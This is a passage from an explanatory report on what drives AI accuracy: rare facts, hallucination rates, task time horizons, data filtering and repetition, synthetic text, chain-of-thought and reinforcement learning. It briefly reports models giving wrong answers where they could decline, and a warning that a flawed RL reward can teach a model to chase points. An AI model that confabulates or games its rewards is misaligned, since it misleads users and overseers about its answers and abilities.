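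*CoLoTa* (2025), which introduced a test of common-sense reasoning about obscure subjects, credits Kandpal and colleagues with evidence that models do worse on obscure questions because the training data contains little about them, and not only because such questions are harder in other ways. Larger models were better at rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to become competitive on questions with little support in the training data.

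Michaud and colleagues' theory of separately learned skills shows why learning rare facts could take so much compute. A fact that is ten times rarer requires ten times as much text to learn. In the earlier example, where frequency falls as the rank to the power −1.5, the model must also have room for 4.6 times as many facts, so learning facts that are ten times rarer takes about 46 times the compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, developers would need almost three years to achieve this increase through scale alone. They can shorten that time by choosing text with more rare facts in it.

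The best models have nevertheless improved quickly at recalling difficult facts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. In the first results, Artificial Analysis (2025), the AI evaluation company where the researchers work, ranked xAI's Grok 4 first for accuracy and suggested that its size and pretraining compute might explain the lead. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then beat it by 14 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

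GPT-5.5 later led the Artificial Analysis ranking with 57%, and Claude Fable 5.2 now leads it with 79% on version 1.1 of the test. The older score may come from an earlier version, so the 22-point gain is approximate. The test selects questions by difficulty, not by how often the facts appear in training text, so it cannot show whether the relation that Kandpal and colleagues found has weakened.

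Developers can also work around the problem by giving a model relevant documents along with the question. Kandpal and colleagues found that this made the model less dependent on what it had seen in training. A system that can search relies more on finding and reading a source, which is a common skill, than on having learned the rare fact.

### Subjects and dialects

The same reasoning applies to whole subjects, languages and dialects. A dialect with few written texts gives a model few examples of its words and grammar, so the model will probably learn it later than standard English.

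Small differences in scaling rate have large effects over several orders of magnitude of compute. Suppose the reducible loss on one subject falls as C^−0.15 and on another as C^−0.10. After a thousandfold increase in compute, 35% of the reducible loss remains on the first subject and 50% on the second. The second would need about 32,000 times the original compute to reach 35%. If it started with the higher loss, scaling would widen its relative disadvantage.

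How much more computation improves accuracy in a subject can depend more on the training data than on the subject. The models that Krajewski and colleagues trained only on web pages stayed near chance on code and mathematics, which a developer could have mistaken for a limit of scaling. Slow improvement in a subject is therefore convincing evidence of a lasting exception to the trend only if accuracy still rises slowly after developers add relevant data.

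### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

When a model does not know a fact, it can guess or decline to answer. Ordinary accuracy scores encourage guessing because they give no credit for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score.

Artificial Analysis measures this separately. Its hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The company also publishes a net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. If a is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate, the net score is:

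a − h(1 − a)

A guess raises this score on average only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. A model with 60% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 59% gets about 36 points, while a less knowledgeable model with 50% accuracy and a rate of 4% gets 48.

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess on questions they cannot answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reports a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In the company's October results, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and in November it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. All three are among their developers' strongest recent models, so the high rates are unlikely to result from a lack of computation.

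Small models can also have low rates. LFM3-1.7B, which has about 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, scores 8%. In an older ranking from Artificial Analysis, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. A low rate doesn't make a model reliable, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero and an accuracy of zero. The rate means little without the accuracy, since the difficult ability is to answer the questions it can get right and decline the rest.

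Progress on combining accuracy with a low hallucination rate has been fast but uneven. The Decoder reported that only four of the 40 models had a net score above zero when the test appeared in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 because of its accuracy, though its hallucination rate was still high. Artificial Analysis attributed Claude 4.1 Opus's high rank mainly to its low hallucination rate, and the high ranks of GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 to their accuracy. The problem has nearly disappeared in some of Google's models but persists in OpenAI's and Anthropic's. This suggests that it depends heavily on how developers train and adjust their models, and that more compute alone will not solve it.

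### Long tasks

A model that makes few mistakes on short questions can still fail at a long project. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives a simple relation between the two. As with answers of several tokens, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The longest task that it completes half the time therefore has this many steps:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

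| Success on each step | Steps at 50% reliability | Steps at 80% reliability | Steps at 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points to a single-step test score, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. For small error rates, the number of steps n that a model can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. The table also shows that the possible length of a task depends heavily on the reliability a user needs. A model that can complete 693 steps half the time can complete only ten if it may fail just once in a hundred attempts.

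The formula assumes that steps are equally hard, that mistakes are independent and that every mistake is fatal. But agents, models that carry out tasks by using software, can test and repair their work. A model that fails on 1% of steps but catches and fixes 90% of those failures is as reliable as one that fails on 0.1% and fixes none. However, an uncorrected mistake can make later steps harder, which would shorten the tasks a model can complete.

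The usual measure of real progress is the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defined it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR (2026) found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months.

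The length of the longest task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, much faster than average loss alone would predict. If errors per step shrank at the same rate as reducible loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, ten times the compute would make the longest task only about 40% longer, and doubling its length would take about a hundred times the compute. At fourfold growth a year, compute rises by only about half in 3.6 months. Errors on these tasks must therefore be falling much faster than average loss, or models must be getting better at catching them, or both.

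The horizon is an imperfect measure, partly because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January version and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that treating the human times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the spread between people's times would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

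The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of how many steps it involves. Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily for longer ones. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

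Performance at work has been much lower than these trends imply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may arise because the extrapolations convert a general benchmark score into a METR horizon, but its size suggests that benchmarks leave out much of what makes work difficult. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

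Long tasks no longer look like a lasting exception to the trend if software can check the work. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. The agents did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgment.

### Work that is hard to check

Judgment is difficult to train because reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. Software can run a program or check a proof, but scoring a research plan may take an expert several hours, and experts may disagree. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their own project, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents researched and wrote.

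Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) describes one of METR's November tests, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But some newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, reached a level on evaluation design that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

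Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that critics confuse AI being worse at some tasks with AI not improving at them. He points to a test from the nonprofit Redwood Research in which models score more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and researchers compare their scores with those of experts. Models have improved steadily for three years and, if that continues, would match the experts in the first half of 2028. In a test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 could not complete any tasks in March 2026, but by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%.

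Another of Todd's examples is a test of research taste, the ability to choose informative experiments. Models design experiments to improve a system, and better designs reach the same result with less compute. Performance on this test began improving faster around the start of 2026. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other abilities, but estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. He expects skills learned on checkable tasks to carry over, and argues that tasks differ more in how long they take to check than in whether they can be checked.

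His examples vary in strength. The legal and philosophical tests are good evidence of progress because experts set the standard. He also cites a newspaper quiz in which readers preferred AI-generated text to passages by famous novelists more than half the time, but a preference between short passages is weak evidence of the ability to write a good novel. His figures on sales of partly AI-generated books measure demand more than quality. All of his tests cover work that people have found a way to score, so if the work that is hardest to score is also the slowest to improve, a survey of benchmarks will miss it. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, told MIT Technology Review that he expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

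The two sides agree that models are currently worse at open-ended work, but they disagree about the trend partly because they describe the gap differently. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, and open-ended work stays two years behind checkable work, then models that can do 40 hours of checkable work can do about 38 minutes of open-ended work. A year later the figures are 320 hours and five hours. The gap has grown from about 39 hours to 315, but the delay is still two years and open-ended work is improving at the same rate. Kapoor and colleagues' chasm would be a break in the trend if the delay grew, for instance from two years to three and then four.

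## How better data changes what a unit of computation buys

Developers can also raise accuracy without using more compute by improving the text a model learns from. Researchers have measured large gains from this, but part of the gain has come from text that resembles the tests, and the supply of good text is limited.

### A small model trained on textbooks

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced phi-1, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes short Python programs. The researchers trained it on about 6 billion tokens of existing code, as well as under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions, all generated by GPT-3.5. To select the existing code, they had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 samples for their value to a student, then trained a simple classifier on those ratings to judge 35 million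 files.

Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems on HumanEval, the programming test OpenAI had used in its GPT-4 forecast. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, solved 33.6%, or about 41% with a special prompt. By the 6ND rule, pretraining took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations for phi-1 and 9 × 10²² for StarCoder, over 200 times as many. That comparison leaves out the compute that went into GPT-3.5.

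Filtering accounted for part of the gain. Models with 350 million parameters levelled off at 12.2% on HumanEval when trained on unfiltered code, but reached 17.7% when trained on filtered code, with less than half as much training. Adding the textbooks raised this to 20.1%. The exercises had the largest effect, lifting the 1.3-billion-parameter model from 29% to 51%. They were also the data most like HumanEval, since both involve writing a function that fits a short description.

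This resemblance led to a dispute over what the score meant. Gunasekar and colleagues searched the exercises for word sequences from HumanEval and found no real matches. But *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) showed that such searches can miss reworded test questions. Training a CodeLlama model on reworded HumanEval problems raised its score from 32.9% to 67.7%. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) cites an estimate that 18.9% of HumanEval problems appear in The Stack, a collection of code that supplied part of phi-1's data.

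The best evidence comes from a stricter test in the phi-1 paper. Gunasekar and colleagues compared the structure and meaning of programs, removed exercises that closely matched a HumanEval problem, and retrained the model.

| HumanEval problems | Number | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained without close matches | StarCoder with special prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close match in the exercises | 71 | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
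| No close match | 93 | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All | 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

The total did not change, so near-copies of test problems do not explain the score. But the original phi-1 beat StarCoder only on the kinds of problem that phi-1's training exercises covered. On 50 unusual problems that a separate team wrote for the test, GPT-4 graded phi-1 at 52% and StarCoder at 51%. Matching a model that took 200 times the compute is still a large gain, although phi-1 worked only in Python and did much worse when a prompt contained grammatical mistakes.

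The same doubt applied to its successor, phi-2. When Microsoft released the model, it acknowledged that public tests might leak into training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K and GSM1k, a new set of similar problems. Phi-2's score fell from 56.9% on GSM8K to 49.5% on GSM1k, while Llama 2 70B's fell only from 53.8% to 51.6%.

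### Filters compared on equal terms

Phi-1 differed from its rivals in more than its data. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison by fixing the network design, training method and compute, and varying only the text. The raw material was 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers ran 416 baseline experiments and judged the models mainly by their scores on MMLU and their average over 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 100.

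The best filter was a simple classifier trained to tell good text from random web pages. Its examples of good text were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. The researchers kept the top 10% of pages, and a model with 7 billion parameters trained on them scored 41.0, compared with 35.7 when the classifier used Wikipedia as its standard of good text. Human judgments of quality poorly predicted which text would help a model.

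Changes that improved the data separately did not always help when combined. Mixing in Wikipedia, books and other curated sources raised the score by 2.2 points when the rest of the text came from C4, a lightly filtered collection, but lowered it by 1.2 points when the rest came from the new filtered set.

Li and colleagues also tested whether results from small models predict which dataset is better for larger ones. Across ten datasets, the scores of models with about 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with those of models with 7 billion. The correlation rose to 0.98 when the smaller models had 3 billion parameters. A developer can therefore usually find the better dataset by training smaller models, at least over this range.

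Finally, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute. That ratio somewhat overstates the value of the data, because Meta trained a small model on far more text than the best split of compute between model size and text would suggest. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, Llama's extra training was worth only about four times the compute at the best split. Leaked test questions probably did not raise the score, since a model of the same size, trained on less text, scored slightly higher on MMLU after the researchers removed passages that overlapped with the test.

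### Six years of data against six years of design

DataComp-LM compared datasets at one moment, whereas Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured data's contribution to progress over time. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open training recipe, which covers the network design, training algorithm and settings, and one public body of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the texts from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, which filters a far larger crawl with a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model. They then trained models on combinations of recipe and text from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ operations.

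Patel and Han compared models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. Loss would not have been a fair measure, since a model does better on text that resembles its own training data. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had produced a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency, and better recipes had produced a 3.7-fold gain.

The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other. Adding one effect for the recipe to one effect for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores. For example, if a newer recipe adds two points and newer text adds five, the two together should add about seven. The other 12% includes noise and any real interaction. If the gains also multiply when measured in compute, the total is about 44-fold. For comparison, at fourfold growth a year, developers' spending on training compute rises 12-fold in under two years.

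It is unclear how well the result applies to the largest models. By an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, training GPT-4 took about two million times as much computation as the largest run in the experiment. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity and gains a lot from carefully selected text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Leading models also train on up to 100 times as much text as they would under the Chinchilla split, and a strict filter would leave so little text that developers would have to repeat it dozens of times.

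The experiment probably also understates the value of better recipes. Many inventions in network design kept large training runs from failing or running out of memory, and a comparison of small runs doesn't measure that benefit. The 3.24-to-1 ratio between data and recipes therefore measures efficiency at small scale, and Patel and Han warn against reading it as the relative importance of the two. The tests were also easy and the models had only pretraining, so the figures are weak evidence about long tasks or the gains from reinforcement learning.

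### Practice for the test

Benchmarks can exaggerate the gains from better data even if no test questions leak. Developers can train on the test task, for example by adding question-and-answer text to pretraining or choosing the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) consider this legitimate, but it makes models hard to compare.

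Researchers tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point after the researchers trained every model further on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU or 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

Part of the newer models' advantage was skill with MMLU's format, in which the model sees all the options and picks one. Newer models had no clear lead on the usual versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, where researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to each answer's text. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both tests in MMLU's format, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Their lead on MMLU almost disappeared when the researchers scored it by the probabilities of the answer texts.

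Practice also lowered the amount of compute at which abilities seemed to emerge. Older models began to beat chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After they trained on 64,000 practice examples, the threshold fell to 5.6 × 10²⁰, less than a twentieth as much. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. Changing the metric to the Brier score did not have this effect, and the rise on MMLU remained sharp.

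The finding is most convincing for multiple-choice tests, where practice can raise a score without adding knowledge. The gain on GSM8K is harder to dismiss as an artifact, because a model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems may actually be better at mathematics. The newer data may also have been better in other ways, even where scores were equal after practice. Still, some of Patel and Han's 12-fold gain could be an artifact of practice, because developers of newer text collections often use benchmark results to choose their filters.

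### How a change in the mix can cause a jump

Data can also produce a sudden rise in real knowledge. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models on web text mixed with short biographies of invented people. They then tested whether the models could supply each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer.

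Models below a certain size learned almost none of the biographies, and slightly larger ones learned most of them. The share of biographies in the mixture had a similar threshold. A model with 410 million parameters scored near zero when biographies made up 30% of the text and about 80% when they made up 40%. At 20%, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of them even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. The jumps also appeared in loss, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

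Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of allocating limited capacity. A model can store only so much information, and training pushes it to store whatever reduces its overall loss the most. Suppose that biographies make up a share r of the text, and each fact has frequency p within that share. Storing one more bit about the biographies then lowers the loss by rp, whatever the size of the model. Storing one more bit about web text is worth less and less as the model grows, because the model has already learned the most useful patterns. If loss on web text falls as A·M^−α, where M is the model's capacity, the value of the next bit is:

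(1 − r) · αA · M^−(α+1)

While the benefit of using another bit of capacity for web text is greater than rp, all capacity is best used for web text. Once that benefit falls below rp, the next bit should go to biographies. Because every biography is equally common, they all become worth learning at the same point.

The minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact should therefore fall as M^−(α+1). Michaud and colleagues' theory of separately learned skills implies the same exponent. Gu and colleagues predicted a value of 1.28 and measured 1.15. At the measured value, a model ten times as large learns facts that are about 14 times as rare. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern for real facts in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how common each fact is.

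The theory also led to a surprising remedy, removing some of the knowledge from the training data. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. Accuracy rose to 37% when the researchers kept half of them and repeated each one more often, but it was near zero when they kept 62.5%. With real Wikipedia biographies, adding short summaries of the key facts let a model learn up to 20 times as many.

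Facts appear with very different frequencies in real collections, so Gu and colleagues expect the jump to be less visible outside such experiments. But an individual fact or procedure can still have a threshold. A specialist dataset that doesn't help a small model may improve a large one, and the broad averages in DataComp-LM could hide this. If a developer raises the share of medical text between two generations of models, for example, accuracy in medicine could jump even though extrapolation from the older models predicted no change.

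### Repeating the same text

Better selection leaves less text to train on, but larger models need more of it. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that data will become the limit because the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. The simplest response is to train on the same text several times. Each complete pass is called an epoch.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find out what repetition is worth. They replaced the number of tokens in the 2022 scaling law with an effective number, D′:

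D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Epochs | Value, as a multiple of the unique text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

Training for four epochs on the same text is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters had a final loss only 0.5% higher after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion. Repeats beyond about 16 epochs add little. The formula overestimates the benefit of extreme repetition, since loss rose partway through some runs with 44 epochs.

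Repetition therefore postpones a shortage by a few years at most. The best split of compute between model size and text requires text to grow with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fourfold a year, the need for text doubles every year. Starting from one pass over all suitable text, a developer would reach four epochs after two years and the formula's limit of 16 times the text after four years. Muennighoff and colleagues found that other kinds of text can ease the shortage somewhat, since adding Python code helped as much as up to doubling the data, even on tests of ordinary language.

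Later experiments suggest that the number of epochs a model can train on the same text with little loss depends on the model. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that this number grows with the training budget per parameter, rather than staying at four. With a fixed amount of unique text, larger models should make fewer passes. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) explains that a larger model starts to overfit the same text sooner, learning its particular wording instead of patterns that carry over. As models grow, they may therefore get fewer useful passes from the same text.

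### Filtering less as compute grows

Developers who keep only the top-ranked pages must repeat them more in training, so how strictly they should filter depends on how much compute they have. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best choice moved from the top 3% of pages towards the top 10% as compute rose. For 10²³ operations, it predicts that keeping the top 10% will work best for one collection and the top 30% for another.

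In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl and trained models on either the whole sample or one of five filtered versions, until more epochs stopped helping. Small models did better on filtered text. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered version. Large models even benefited from added web pages whose words had been shuffled, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

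The compute needed for unfiltered text to beat filtered text rises steeply with the amount of text. For the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would beat RefinedWeb, a standard filtered version, at about 10³⁰ operations. They put the largest pretraining runs at around 5 × 10²⁶, and a 2,000-fold increase would take five or six years at fourfold annual growth. The estimate is very uncertain because their largest sample was 10 billion tokens, 24,000 times smaller than the full collection. There is better support for the general trend, which implies that gains from strict filtering should shrink as compute budgets grow.

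Strict filtering can still produce better models at moderate compute budgets. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that repeating a small, carefully selected set of German text well beyond four epochs worked better than training on new, randomly selected German text. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes models trained with four passes over about 570 billion high-quality tokens, because its researchers had found that this worked better than one pass over a larger, lower-quality collection.

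### Text written by models

Developers can also have a model write new training text, usually by rewriting existing documents as tutorials, tables or questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, measured how much of this helps once the cost of the rewriting is included. If the model being trained has N parameters, the rewriter has N_r, and a share R of the D training tokens is rewritten, the total compute is:

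C = 6ND + 4N_r·D·R

The second term matters less as the trained model grows. With a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter and a share of 32%, rewriting takes over three times as much compute as training a 100-million-parameter model, but under 2% as much as training a 22-billion-parameter one. This is one reason the best share rose with compute, from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²². The forecast loss for the largest run was within 1.1% of the actual loss.

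The model trained in that run also did better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text, using a tenth of the rewriter's training compute, so a model can outperform the one whose output it learns from. Compared with training on natural text alone, adding rewrites reduced prediction error by about 1% on Wikipedia articles and 37% on computer code. The rewriter had trained on collections of code and mathematics that the natural text lacked, so much of the gain on code came from knowledge passed on by the rewriter. A company training the most capable model in the world has no better-informed rewriter to supply such knowledge.

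A second experiment came closer to that situation. Roberts and colleagues used only 5 billion tokens of natural text and trained a rewriter on that text alone, with the same number of parameters as the final model. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on the natural text began to get worse after three epochs. At every size tested, models trained on a mix of natural text and rewrites beat the best natural-only run. The rewriter had no outside information, so the improvement must have come from using the same text better, perhaps because varied wording discourages a model from memorizing exact sentences. The largest model had only 3 billion parameters, and nobody has published a comparable test near the scale of the leading models.

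### Where data gains should continue and where they should run out

Better data should keep raising accuracy longest in subjects where good text exists but makes up a small part of the training mix. Increasing that text's share, wording it more compactly or adding rewritten versions can bring facts and procedures past the threshold at which a model learns them. Small models should also keep benefiting, since they have the least capacity to waste on poor text. Patel and Han add that AI systems may soon speed up the search for better data, because much of that search consists of training small models on different mixtures and comparing the results.

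The gains from selecting general web text should run out first. A developer can remove the worst pages only once, and the largest models lose less from keeping them. Repeating the remaining text then helps for a limited number of epochs. Rewriting it extends the supply, but researchers have not yet measured how far at large scale. Neither method adds facts that the original text lacks. For those, developers need new sources, such as experts paid to write or records of models attempting tasks that software can check.

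## Training and reasoning techniques that raise accuracy without lowering loss

Better data improves a model during pretraining, but developers can also raise accuracy afterward by prompting the model differently, letting it reason for longer or training it further on problems with known answers. None of this changes the base model's loss, so a forecast based only on loss will miss the improvement.

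### Writing out the steps

In 2022, Google researchers found that large language models solved more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt included a few solved examples with the reasoning written out. The models then wrote out their own reasoning before answering. This technique, chain-of-thought prompting, does not change the model's parameters.

Writing out intermediate steps probably helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, about 2N operations for N parameters. A model that must immediately give the product of 17 and 24 has to do the whole calculation at once. If it first writes that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, each step is easy, and it can refer back to both results when adding them.

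To compare such techniques with larger training runs, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain. It is calculated in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its performance again with the technique added.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to do equally well.
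4. Divide C′ by C.

Google trained all its PaLM models on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size. The model with 540 billion parameters took about nine times as much compute as the one with 62 billion. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting improved the smaller model's score by more than switching to the larger model did, so the compute-equivalent gain was about 9. The gain was over 67 on a puzzle about joining letters from different words, but smaller on many other tests. Davidson and colleagues also found smaller gains in a later set of models.

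Chain-of-thought prompting makes answers up to ten times as long, which raises inference compute. But each token from the 62-billion-parameter model takes only about a ninth as much compute as a token from the larger model. The smaller model with chain-of-thought prompting therefore needs about as much compute per answer as the larger model without it, and it saves compute in training.

Davidson and colleagues examined 14 techniques, including web browsing and programs that let models work as agents. Most of those they could measure had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and some were above 20. Any further training typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, but inference compute varied more. One method had a model write 100 solutions to each problem and used a second model, trained to spot mistakes, to pick the best. This improved performance on a mathematics test as much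 as increasing training compute more than 26-fold would, but it took about 200 times the inference compute.

Compute-equivalent gain depends on the test as well as the technique. If a technique adds ten points to a score and ten times the training compute would add 20, the gain is about 3. If ten times the compute would add only two points, the gain is 100,000. The highest figure Davidson and colleagues give, over 3,900, is for training a model to follow instructions, which models learn slowly from pretraining on web text. The same training brought no gain on many other language tests, so a large value on one test is weak evidence of a general improvement.

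### Learning from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning can train a model to reason well, instead of relying on examples in the prompt. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual approach, which needs problems whose answers software can check. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give a detailed version:

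1. The model receives a problem, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a programming task with tests.
2. It writes 16 solutions, each with its own reasoning.
3. Software checks the final answers and rewards the correct ones. It does not judge the reasoning.
4. The training program works out each solution's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
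5. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those in the others less likely. A limit on each adjustment keeps training stable.
6. The updated model moves on to other problems, and the process repeats.

If four of the 16 solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 0.16% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. The method is therefore much better at making occasional successes frequent than at producing the first one.

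RL also gives the model much less information than pretraining, which provides a correction at every token. In RL, a solution of 10,000 tokens receives a single mark, right or wrong. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that RL provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per hour of training.

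Reinforcement learning (RL) also needs sound scoring, because a model's reward can rise without its ability improving. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments. According to the article, Kaplan warns that a flaw in how even one of them awards rewards can teach a model to chase points.

### Models with the same loss

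In December, Kaplan compared the pretraining losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The table uses figures reported by 机器之心 and by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

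| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and it scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. Epoch AI, which publishes the original index, found that the highest score among models without such training rose by about 6 points a year, so a 15.5-point gain would take over two and a half years at that rate. On Epoch AI's public index, o1 and o3 score 142.7 and 147.1, similar to their scores on Anthropic's version.

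GPT-4.5 improved mainly through pretraining. It had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, but it still scored below o1 and o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's abilities, not a maximum. Even the minimum is approximate, since an unreleased Anthropic model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 versus 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 versus 177.4).

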